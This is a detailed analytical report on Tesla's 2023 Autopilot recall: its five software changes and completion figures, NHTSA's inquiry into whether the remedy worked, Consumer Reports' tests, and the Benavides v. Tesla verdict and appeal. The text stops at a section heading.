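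Tesla called the recall voluntary, and NHTSA never ordered it. But the agency had made its expectations clear, and its database lists its own Office of Defects Investigation as the initiator, according to Justia's *TESLA MODEL S 2022* (2023). The software was largely ready by the time Tesla decided on the recall, since new cars had it two days later.

### What Tesla conceded

In describing the defect, Tesla wrote that, in certain circumstances with Autosteer on, the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA later quoted this as "may be insufficient", which means the same. Tesla did not specify the circumstances, but it estimated that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect.

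Tesla described three kinds of misuse that might increase the risk of a collision. A driver might be unprepared to intervene, might not realise that Autosteer was off, or might not realise that it was running where it worked less well. These roughly match the frontal, override and loss-of-traction crashes in NHTSA's analysis.

Tesla wrote that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" NHTSA's investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis." It left the cause of the defect blank and, under field evidence, listed nine warranty claims that might be related, whereas NHTSA based its findings on 467 crashes. Warranty claims are a poor measure of this defect because a driver who crashes while looking at a phone is unlikely to file one.

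Tesla also wrote "misuse" without "foreseeable", an omission that matters because the 1975 ruling against General Motors covers foreseeable misuse. NHTSA used the word on the day the recall became public, saying that Autopilot's method of keeping drivers attentive could be inadequate and "can lead to foreseeable misuse of the system". The agency also blamed Tesla's "unique design" in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Tesla Recalling 2 Million US Vehicles Over Autopilot Safeguards* (2023).

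When NHTSA closed the investigation four months later, it wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". The agency and Tesla agreed that the controls might be too weak, but not on why drivers stopped watching the road or whether Autopilot's design had encouraged them to.

### The five changes

Tesla described the remedy in general terms in its filing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, has the clearest list of the changes and pairs each one with the problem it was meant to solve.

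The single-pull option was for drivers who cancelled Autosteer without realising it. In the usual setting, a driver pulled the right-hand stalk twice to start Autopilot. A hard turn of the wheel then cancelled Autosteer but left TACC on. With single pull, one movement of the stalk starts both functions and a steering override cancels both. The car then slows noticeably, so the driver should realise that he has to steer.

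The option stayed off on cars that received it by update until the driver selected it in a menu, and the driver could switch it off again. Tesla told owners that it would "help simplify activation and disengagement", according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2023.44.30.2* (2023). Tesla explained in the notes that cancelling Autosteer in this mode returns the car to manual driving, but not that the option was meant to prevent crashes after an accidental override, so many owners could reasonably have taken it for a convenience. The option also made Autopilot easier to switch on, although NHTSA had already criticised how easy that was.

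Tesla also made the attention requirements stricter when a car using Autosteer off the highway approached traffic lights or stop signs, so that the driver would be watching before reaching the junction. But many junctions have no light or sign facing drivers on the main road. At Delray Beach, the stop sign was for the truck leaving the farm, so the stricter requirements would probably not have applied to the Tesla.

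Tesla also increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, because some drivers let go of the wheel or looked away almost immediately, as at Delray Beach and in the study of 16 Tesla owners. NHTSA's letter does not specify how long the stricter monitoring lasts, and Tesla left this change out of the list of recall improvements it showed owners.

The heaviest penalty was a suspension of about one week, meant for drivers who repeatedly stopped supervising the car. It worked in stages:

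1. A driver received a strike when an alert escalated or when the car had to warn him frequently. NHTSA noted that other factors might also be necessary.
2. Three strikes led to a strikeout, which switched Autopilot off for the rest of the trip.
3. Three or five strikeouts led to the suspension. The limit was five in cars with a cabin camera and three in cars without one, as the Tesla news site Teslarati reported.

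Before the recall, a driver who was locked out of Autopilot could use it again on the next trip. After the recall, strikeouts accumulated across trips, so drivers had a reason to avoid even the first one. Tesla counted strikeouts per car, regardless of who was driving, and did not count times when the driver turned Autopilot off manually.

In the month-long Model 3 study by Mueller and colleagues, one of the 14 drivers had 12 lockouts, and none of the others had more than two. If each lockout counted as a strikeout, only that driver would have reached either limit. The suspension therefore penalizes unusually persistent misuse, and a driver may still avoid it by nudging the wheel at the first prompt.

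Tesla later made the count more lenient. From May 2024, it removed one strikeout for every seven days without another, according to *Tesla cabin camera will watch over drivers for road attention* (Zlatev, 2024). Under that rule, a driver locked out once every eight days would never be suspended. Tesla still suspended drivers. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man’s Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* describes an owner whose screen showed that he had lost both Autosteer and Full Self-Driving until 11 October 2025.

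In the last change, Tesla enlarged the text of the attention warning on the Model 3 and Model Y and moved it higher on the centre screen, closer to the driver's line of sight. Drivers should notice it sooner and spend less time looking down to read it. This addressed a problem seen in the Model 3 study, where the old alerts had drawn drivers' eyes from the road to the screen. The Model S and Model X did not get this change.

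### What stayed the same

Drivers could still use Autopilot off the highway. Tesla told owners on its recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, that neither the recall nor the remedy disabled Autosteer. In its Part 573 report to a federal agency, Tesla wrote that Autosteer "is designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", except when it operates with a separate city-streets feature. In the same report, the company promised extra checks for people who used Autosteer beyond that limit.

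The NTSB had asked for a restriction in 2017, but the recall software still let drivers switch on Autosteer on the roads where the Williston and Delray Beach crashes happened. Tesla's approach was less disruptive for owners who used Autosteer carefully on such roads, but it still depended on the car detecting when a driver had stopped paying attention.

Cars without a cabin camera continued to rely on steering-wheel torque to detect driver inattention. NHTSA considered the torque prompts important, and during the investigation it had objected to an Autopilot configuration that let people drive for long periods without one. But a hand resting on the wheel could still satisfy the sensor. The lower limit of three strikeouts penalized drivers of these cars sooner once a lapse was detected, but it did not improve detection.

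None of the five changes directly addressed skids on wet roads, which accounted for 145 of the 467 crashes. Tesla released a separate update to reduce hydroplaning crashes. It also kept the name "Autopilot" and still had Autosteer switch off when a driver steered, although NHTSA had criticised both. With the single-pull option, correcting the steering switched off automatic speed control as well.

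### Delivery and completion

Tesla sent the remedy over the air in software version 2023.44.30, so owners did not need to visit a workshop and could choose when to install it. Cars with a cabin camera and Autopilot Hardware 3 or 4, the newer onboard computers, received it first. Tesla promised the update "at a later date" for Hardware 3 cars without a cabin camera and for cars with older hardware. The same release included Apple Podcasts, an optional goat-scream sound for locking the car, and updates to the car's arcade games.

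The company then reported its progress to the agency every quarter. The table gives selected figures from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

| End of quarter | Cars counted as remedied | Share of 2,031,220 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

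Tesla submitted the last of these figures on 28 January 2026, in its eighth quarterly report on the recall. After eight quarterly reports, the law requires only annual ones, as Ansley, the head of NHTSA's recall management division, told Tesla in a letter about another recall.

By then 23,728 cars still had not received the recall remedy, and the number completed had risen by only 1,858 in the previous three months. Some of the unrepaired cars are probably no longer on the road. Tesla listed none as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is implausible for a fleet this large with cars dating back to 2012.

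The completion rate is still very high. For comparison, Tesla recalled 3,470 cars in 2023 because the second-row seat frame might not be properly secured. After eleven quarters, it had completed the recall on 2,743 of them, or 79 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130* (2026). One small recall is not a fair test, but it makes sense that more owners accept a download than book a repair.

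### Installation and effectiveness

Once a mechanic has secured a seat frame correctly, the hazard is gone whatever the owner does, but the Autopilot update can prevent a crash only if it changes how somebody drives. The car has to detect a lapse in attention, and the driver has to respond by looking at the road, not just touching the wheel, early enough to brake or steer.

The 98.8 percent figure counts cars that NHTSA defines as "remedied", meaning cars that received the remedy, cars found on inspection not to need it and cars returned to inventory. It does not measure whether the recall prevents accidental overrides or keeps drivers engaged. A car counts even if its owner has never turned on single pull, in which case the recall has done nothing about accidental overrides except offer a setting. It also counts if the driver has learned to satisfy the new checks as easily as the old ones.

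Comparing crash rates per mile on Autopilot with and without the update, for similar cars on similar roads, would provide better evidence. When NHTSA began examining the remedy in 2024, it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, along with counts of warnings, strikes and suspensions. It also asked whether Tesla had tested each of the five changes on human participants and whether it had predicted how many crashes each would prevent.

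NHTSA received Tesla's first response on 1 July 2024. Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) confirms that no public version exists, so outsiders cannot use the response to find out whether Tesla tested any of the changes on drivers before sending them to two million cars.

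## Whether the recall remedy worked

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed its second Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009 to find out whether Tesla's remedy was adequate. The query covered the same cars as the recall. NHTSA wanted to know whether Autopilot's controls now dealt with misuse, drivers' confusion about which functions were on, and use on unsuitable roads. NHTSA had published no conclusion by December 2026. The public evidence is mainly the concerns that led NHTSA to open the query and some tests by Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation.

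### Twenty crashes in updated cars

NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In its 6 May letter to Tesla, it sorted them into the three categories it had used in the earlier investigation. The table compares these 20 crashes with the 467 earlier ones, and with the 216 of those 467 that came from mandatory crash reports. Such reports were also the main source for the 20.

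| Category | With the remedy | Share | Share of the 467 | Share of the 216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 9 | 45% | 45% | 31% |
| Loss of traction | 6 | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Inadvertent override of Autosteer | 5 | 25% | 24% | 26% |

The mix of crash types is almost the same among the new crashes as among the 467. A remedy that had no effect would leave the mix unchanged, but so would one that cut all three types equally, and 20 crashes are too few to distinguish between the last two columns. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists no injuries or deaths among the 20 crashes.

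The number of crashes over time seems more favourable to Tesla. The 216 crashes happened in about a year. At that rate, there would have been roughly 80 in the 19 weeks between the recall and the query, four times as many as NHTSA found in updated cars. This comparison is also unreliable, because many cars received the update partway through those weeks and NHTSA called its count preliminary.

Some reports may also have arrived too late for the count. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. If similar delays affected early 2024, the count of 20 was too low.

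A crash in an updated Tesla does not by itself show that the remedy failed, because the remedy works by changing what drivers do, and some drivers would still crash even if it made most of them more attentive. Single incidents are stronger evidence in the case of Waymo, whose driverless cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a software recall, leading NHTSA to open a query in November 2026. Waymo's software alone decides whether the car stops, so each new incident is direct evidence against the fix.

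Later crashes at emergency scenes are also hard to interpret because they may not have involved Autopilot. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that hit a parked patrol car on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. RQ24-009 excludes Full Self-Driving, so the crash may have no bearing on the Autopilot remedy.

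### Tests with the camera covered

NHTSA also tested the remedy at its Vehicle Research and Test Center. With the cabin camera covered, it could not find a difference between the original and updated software in when driver warnings began.

Fortune (2024) reported this result as a failure to find any difference between the old and new warnings, and mentioned the covered camera only as something NHTSA would examine further. The covered camera matters because the car then has to rely on steering-wheel torque. The result therefore suggests that the recall did not change the torque timer, but it does not show whether warnings came sooner when the camera had a clear view. NHTSA's test also measured only when the warnings began, so it did not assess the larger text or the one-week suspension.

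The finding is probably most relevant to cars without a cabin camera, whose drivers are always in a similar position. NHTSA has not published the models, software versions or timings, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

Consumer Reports had tested Autopilot before the recall and did so again afterwards.

| Test | Car and software | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recall | Model Y and Model S, software 11.0 | Covered the camera; separately, looked away with hands on the wheel | Autopilot ran with the camera covered; no warnings while hands stayed on the wheel |
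| December 2023 | Model S with the recall update | Covered the camera; used roads that were not controlled-access highways | Autopilot ran in both cases |
| Early 2024 | Updated Autopilot | Fuller evaluation, including a covered camera | Autopilot ran on all road types without warning |

Kelly Funkhouser, who led the December testing, welcomed the more readable warning text but said that the new software "doesn't go far enough to prevent misuse" (techyes, *Teslas autopilot fix doesnt go far enough*, 2023; Fortune, 2023). She also said the other changes were difficult to test because Tesla had been vague about what they were. In the fuller evaluation, Consumer Reports judged the strikes policy too unreliable to encourage safer driving (Jalopnik, *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough, Consumer Reports Says*).

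These tests show that a driver could disable the camera and keep using Autopilot both before and after the recall, but not how many drivers do so. After an earlier Consumer Reports demonstration, Teslarati objected that the testers had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and the same objection applies here. Most of the drivers in NHTSA's crash files seem to have simply stopped watching the road, rather than taped over a camera to evade supervision. Still, covering a camera takes seconds and is easy to foresee. Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable when the camera had no usable picture, although this might also have locked out some drivers at night.

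The most relevant result may be one from before the recall. Tesla North's *Consumer Reports Praises Ford, GM Driver Monitoring Systems, But Not Tesla* reports that the camera shortened how long drivers could take their hands off the wheel if it detected them looking away from the road. But drivers who kept their hands on the wheel got no warning, wherever they looked. This matters because drivers in NHTSA's emergency-scene crashes also had their hands on the wheel. Repeating this test on the recall software, with the camera uncovered, would test the remedy better than covering the camera.

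### Changes during and outside the recall

The benefit of the optional single-pull setting depends on how many owners use it. If a tenth of owners used it, and it prevented every crash after an accidental override in their cars, it would prevent only about a tenth of such crashes overall. NHTSA's testers also found that a driver could change the setting while driving.

Owners also have a reason to leave it off. Consumer Reports complained that a driver who steers round a pothole in this mode also loses adaptive cruise control. Cancelling cruise control is how the safeguard works, but drivers probably swerve round potholes far more often than they override Autosteer by accident, and some may be annoyed enough by the interruption to go back to the old setting.

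After releasing the remedy, Tesla also adjusted the "sensitivity and sample window" of the extra monitoring that follows Autopilot's activation. These terms seem to mean how readily the system reacts to inattention and how long a period it considers. NHTSA did not disclose whether the change made the monitoring stricter or more lenient. Two cars that both count as remedied may therefore monitor their drivers differently, so a fair comparison needs each car's software version, which NHTSA requested for every crash.

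Before the recall, NHTSA had also told Tesla about two other problems: hydroplaning, and high-speed collisions at captive turn lanes, where a driver who stays in the lane has to turn. Tesla then addressed both through ordinary updates. The agency asked why Tesla had left these updates out of the recall and whether it intended to file a recall for them. A recall requires the manufacturer to notify owners and report its progress publicly, whereas an ordinary update can arrive with little explanation.

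Tesla could reasonably argue that the two updates improved the car's driving, while the recall concerned the driver's supervision. But NHTSA's case for the recall included skids. The separate update for skids also makes the remedy harder to judge, because it alone could have caused any fall in skids during 2024.

### Tesla's case and its critics

Philip Koopman, an automated-driving researcher, told the Associated Press that Tesla had attempted the "least possible remedy". He thought NHTSA's letter showed that the recall was an attempt to pacify the agency and had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. His criticism of Tesla's effort has some support, because Tesla made one safeguard optional and continued to allow Autopilot off the highway. But the letter is weaker evidence that the recall did little than Koopman suggests, because NHTSA was listing concerns at the start of an investigation.

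When Tesla filed the recall, the engineering professor Missy Cummings pointed out that the company had not said it would confine Autopilot to controlled-access highways, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune carried in December 2023. Funkhouser's drives confirmed that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to those roads. Because Tesla had not promised this restriction, the disagreement is about whether the remedy should have included it.

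Tesla answered NHTSA in confidence, so its full defence of the remedy is not public. Its general position is that drivers remain responsible. It could also point out that no alert can stop every lapse, and that changing a monitoring setting after release may show that engineers are learning from experience.

Tesla's published safety figures offer a little evidence that the remedy worked. They imply that crashes per mile on Autopilot fell by about 24 percent between the fourth quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. But the two quarters have different weather, and Tesla also changed other software and the cars themselves in between. Some of the heaviest users may also have moved to Full Self-Driving, leaving a different group of drivers on Autopilot. The crash rate could therefore have fallen even if the remedy had no effect.

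### How many miles a comparison would need

Suppose that before the recall, drivers on Autopilot had one crash of NHTSA's three types for every 10 million miles (an invented rate). Whether 20 later crashes amount to a lower rate depends on how many miles people drove on Autopilot with the remedy installed.

| Miles with the remedy (illustrative) | Crashes expected at the old rate | What 20 crashes would suggest |
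|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 | The crash rate doubled |
| 200 million | 20 | The crash rate stayed the same |
| 400 million | 40 | The crash rate halved |

Even if the mileage were known, chance would leave the crash rate uncertain. A count of 20 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an underlying average of about 12 to 31. In the middle row, the true crash rate could therefore be anywhere from 39 percent lower than before to 54 percent higher.

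If *a* and *b* are the crash rates per million miles before and after the remedy, a useful comparison needs about 7.85 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)² million miles in each period, by a standard approximation. That mileage gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The table applies the formula to the invented rate of one crash per 10 million miles.

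| True fall in the crash rate | Miles needed in each period | Expected crashes before | Expected crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 470 million | 47 | 24 |
| 25 percent | 2.2 billion | 220 | 165 |
| 10 percent | 14.9 billion | 1,490 | 1,340 |

If the real crash rate were half the invented one, researchers would need twice the miles to collect the same number of crashes. Mandatory reports had recorded 216 crashes of the three types in about a year, so detecting a fall of a quarter would take roughly a year of equally complete reports both before and after the recall. NHTSA opened its query 19 weeks after the recall.

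Comparing one type of crash at a time would take longer. That year of reports included only 68 frontal crashes, so detecting a 25% fall in them would take more than three years of reports on each side of the recall. Fatal crashes are rarer still. NHTSA had identified 13 in more than five years, but detecting even a halving would require 47 in the period before the recall.

Tesla's fleet probably covers enough miles for the broader comparison. If two million cars each travelled 12,000 miles a year, a tenth of them on Autopilot, they would cover 2.4 billion Autopilot miles annually. The main obstacle for outsiders is that Tesla does not publish Autopilot mileage separately for cars with and without the remedy.

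### What would show that the remedy worked

Mileage also has to come from comparable driving. Winter brings more skids, for instance, and the 19 weeks before the query ran from December to April. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage back to January 2021, which would let it compare the same seasons. It also asked for weekly figures for the period after the recall, which would let it compare cars driven in the same weeks.

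The best time to compare cars with and without the remedy was the first few weeks of the rollout. By the end of June 2024, only about 114,000 cars still lacked it. Many of those had older hardware or owners who were slow to install updates, so comparing them with the rest of the fleet would partly measure those differences. NHTSA requested each car's installation date, which could help analysts compare the same car before and after installing it.

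The agency requested several other measures that could reveal an effect sooner than crashes would.

| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on-wheel warnings | Whether cars warned drivers more often | A rise could mean stricter monitoring or less attentive drivers |
| Strikes, strikeouts and suspensions | Whether the same cars had repeated lapses | A fall could mean drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time |
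| Cars with single pull on, by week | How many drivers the setting could help | Drivers might still fail to notice the car slowing |
| Time between the last warning and a crash | Whether the car had detected a problem | It leaves out crashes that a warning prevented |
| Tests on human participants | Whether drivers watched the road more | People may behave better when they know researchers are observing |

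Warnings and strikeouts alone are poor evidence of whether the remedy worked because drivers adapt to them, as they did in the month-long Model 3 study. If Tesla's data showed fewer strikeouts after the recall, NHTSA would still need to know where drivers were looking.

A controlled trial could measure that directly. Researchers would randomly assign drivers to the old or the recall software, film them for a month or more and count long glances away from the road. Some drivers should have a hand on the wheel while looking away, since that was the weakness in the earlier monitoring. Long glances are common, so a trial would need far fewer miles than a crash comparison. But fewer long glances do not guarantee fewer crashes, so researchers would still need fleet data to check whether crashes fell.

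NHTSA asked Tesla about tests on human participants and predicted crash reductions. It also asked how many people at Tesla worked on human factors, the study of how people use machines, and what qualifications the company had required of them. The answers would show whether Tesla had reason to expect the remedy to work when it released it.

NHTSA has not published a numerical threshold for judging whether the remedy worked. No monitoring prevents all misuse, so a strict reading of Tesla's defect notice, which refers to controls that may not "prevent driver misuse", would set a standard no remedy could meet. A fairer test would be whether drivers have fewer long lapses in attention with the remedy, whether the improvement lasts once they know when the alerts come, and whether crashes per comparable mile fall by more than the separate updates can explain.

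### The investigation since 2024

Tesla had to answer NHTSA's 17 requests by 1 July 2024 or risk a civil penalty of up to $27,168 per violation per day, capped at about $136 million. Tesla's first response was confidential, and NHTSA expected the next response on 1 August.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) then extended Tesla's deadline to 28 August for the questions most relevant to the remedy, which covered the five changes, Tesla's use of human factors and the updates outside the recall. A second memo with the same title, dated 27 August, allowed another week for attachments about those updates because Tesla had reported technical difficulties with NHTSA's new online portal. No later public document on the case has been found.

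The query was still open in April 2026, according to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party list. None of the ten newest cases in NHTSA's own database in early December 2026 was about Autopilot. No closing report, upgrade to an engineering analysis or further recall from the query is known, so it is probably still open after more than two and a half years, although NHTSA could have closed it after April without attracting much notice.

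Documents in these investigations are often kept secret. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents in NHTSA's Full Self-Driving file were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

NHTSA has accepted software fixes in other Tesla cases on evidence that was easier to collect. In July 2026 it closed an investigation into unexpected braking, which it had opened after about 300 complaints. After Tesla's updates, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). The agency also considered the demonstrated safety risk low.

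Owner complaints would be a poor measure of whether the Autopilot remedy worked. Although drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, they are unlikely to complain that it let them look at their phones. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists no owner complaints for RQ24-009, even though the agency had already found 20 crashes.

The public record therefore shows that the remedy had gaps, but not whether it made Autopilot safer or by how much. NHTSA may already have the mileage and crash data needed to work that out. It could publish the crash rates without releasing Tesla's files, much as it published crash counts and timings when it closed the previous investigation.

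## Court cases on who was responsible

A recall doesn't compensate people hurt in crashes, so they or their families have to sue for damages. Juries have had to decide whether a driver who ignores clear instructions is solely responsible for a crash, or whether the manufacturer shares responsibility if it could have expected the driver's inattention. Tesla won two such trials in California in 2023. In August 2025 it lost *Benavides v. Tesla* in Florida, where a federal jury awarded about $243 million against it.

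The question resembles the foreseeable-misuse test in recall law, except that a jury has to decide whether a defect caused one particular crash, and it can divide the fault.

### The Key Largo crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton. He was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction on Card Sound Road at about 62 mph, left the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

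McGee had set the cruise control to 45 mph, the speed limit, and then pressed the accelerator to go faster. Tesla (2025) said in a post-trial motion that he kept his foot on the accelerator and a hand on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds before the crash. In the last 75 seconds, the car gave him one audible alert and four visual ones, including a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that McGee said the car gave him no warning before the crash. He may have meant that it didn't warn him about the junction or the parked car, since none of the alerts Tesla described concerned either.

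The driver had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, about one every four days. One came on the same drive as the crash. He could end each strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He knew the road, and he agreed that on dozens of earlier trips the car had stopped at that sign only because he braked. He also accepted that watching the road was his job with Autopilot on, and that he would not have crashed if he had done so. Tesla's position was that he had overridden the system, rather than misunderstood it or become complacent, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

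The company also argued that if a manufacturer has to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses a safety feature, it has a reason not to offer that feature. It said almost any safety feature, even a seat belt, may encourage a few people to take more risks while protecting many others.

Tesla's best point is that McGee was controlling the speed with the accelerator, whereas Brown and Huang had left it to the car. His hand on the wheel is a weaker point, because drivers in many of the crashes NHTSA investigated also had their hands on the wheel but failed to react. The incentive argument depends on what the jury was penalising, because Tesla could have kept Autopilot and made it harder to switch back on after a strikeout.

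### Three alleged defects

Two experts, Alan Moore and the engineering professor Missy Cummings, testified for the plaintiffs about the design. The table lists their criticisms alongside Tesla's replies.

| Alleged defect | Proposed alternative | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot ran on a two-lane road with stop signs, outside its operational design domain | Use maps to restrict it to suitable roads | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance, only the Cadillac CT6 did this, and it was a hands-free system |
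| The car judged attention by hands on the wheel, and a driver could end a lockout within moments | A driver-facing camera; a longer lockout | Only four cars used such cameras, and McGee was holding the wheel |
| The car neither braked for the parked Tahoe nor warned of it | React to obstacles outside the lane | No 2019 car did, and trying to would have caused more false braking |

Florida law has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The jury must consider the technical knowledge available when the manufacturer built the car, not when the crash happened.

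The braking theory looks weakest under that rule. The Model S detected the Tahoe, but Tesla said it did so in "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot control the car. NHTSA had also found in 2017 that no manufacturer had designed its automatic braking to handle even crossing traffic.

The other two theories rely on technology that existed in 2019. The CT6 had both a map restriction and a camera, which shows that they were feasible, though not that they were standard. It is harder to show that either would have prevented this crash. Under the braking assumptions used for the earlier crashes, a car at 62 mph needs about 320 feet to stop. It covers that distance in 3.5 seconds at full speed, so a camera would have had to get McGee's eyes back on the road at least that long before impact.

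The lockout theory best fits the facts. One expert said that a longer lockout after the strikeout on that drive would have prevented the crash. McGee would then have had to steer for himself while looking for his phone, though he might have reached for it anyway. Tesla called the expert's opinion speculative, but Judge Beth Bloom left the question to the jury. A longer lockout would have required only a software change. The one-week suspension that Tesla introduced in the 2023 recall would have applied to McGee long before the crash.

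The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn McGee adequately. The warnings in the owner's manual appeared unambiguous to Bloom, but she let the claim go to trial partly because the plaintiffs said the manual was too hard to reach, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reported. The manual was available only on the car's touchscreen. Tesla answered that McGee had never read it or the printed manuals for his other cars.

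### The division of fault and the damages

The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation.

| Award | Jury's total | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
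| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$329 million** | **$242.6 million** |

Punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Before the trial, Tesla reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

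Tesla blamed the size of the award partly on evidence it considered irrelevant, which the plaintiffs had used to accuse it of hiding crash data. Bloom found no bad faith and ruled that the accusation could not support punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt". Cummings later told a reporter she thought the jury had awarded the punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not on the jury, but her impression supports Tesla's complaint that some of the $200 million may have had little to do with Autopilot's design.

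### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Tesla's arguments about punitive damages may be stronger than those about fault. The family of the driver killed at Delray Beach had sued in state court, in *Tesla v. Banner*. In 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled that the family could not ask for punitive damages, because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with all industry and regulatory standards. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such rulings. Before the trial, Bloom held that *Banner* was different because the court there seemed to have had no evidence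 that Tesla knew of the dangers or that other manufacturers had avoided them. Tesla replied that the Banner family had presented much the same evidence.

Complying with regulations is weak evidence of care in this case, because no federal standard covered driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. Following industry practice is stronger evidence, because many manufacturers at the time relied on steering-wheel torque to monitor drivers.

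Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it could reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation. Tesla calculates the cap from its own share of the compensation, which would limit punitive damages to $127.7 million and bring the total to about $170 million. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensation, the $200 million in punitive damages is well within it. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share of the compensation, which would make the total about $85 million.

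The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told the appeals court that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No ruling on the appeal was known in early December 2026.

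### Why the jury could not read the NTSB's reports

The NTSB had criticised Autopilot's monitoring and its use on unsuitable roads well before the Key Largo crash. The jurors could not see those conclusions because a federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), bars any part of an NTSB report from evidence in a suit for damages "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report".

The plaintiffs argued that these words exclude only the report on the crash being litigated, so they could use the report on Williston. Bloom disagreed in her *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), writing that a "matter" could also be an alleged design defect that two crashes have in common. The plaintiffs' reading is at least as natural, but hers fits the purpose of the law better. Congress wanted the NTSB to speak freely about preventing future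 accidents. If its conclusions could decide lawsuits, companies and victims would have more reason to try to influence them. Manufacturers also take part in the investigations, as Tesla did at first after the Mountain View crash.

The bar does not cover individual investigators' factual reports, which record their findings without the Board's view of the cause. Bloom allowed the plaintiffs to use such reports, and evidence of three earlier crashes at Williston, at Delray Beach and in Kanagawa, Japan, in the *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). In Kanagawa, a Model X sped up after the vehicle ahead moved aside, much as the car at Culver City had. Tesla objected that none of those drivers had been pressing the accelerator, holding the wheel or reaching for a dropped object. Bloom ruled that the jury could weigh those differences,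 because all three drivers had been distracted despite Tesla's monitoring.

One of her supporting facts, that one of the three drivers had been watching a film, is doubtful. She apparently meant Brown, but NHTSA's crash investigators had found no evidence of films in his car.

The ban does not cover NHTSA's reports. NHTSA had identified 211 frontal crashes, and Bloom let the jury hear about the ones before the Key Largo crash, but only as evidence that Tesla knew of a possible problem.

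### The cases Tesla won or settled

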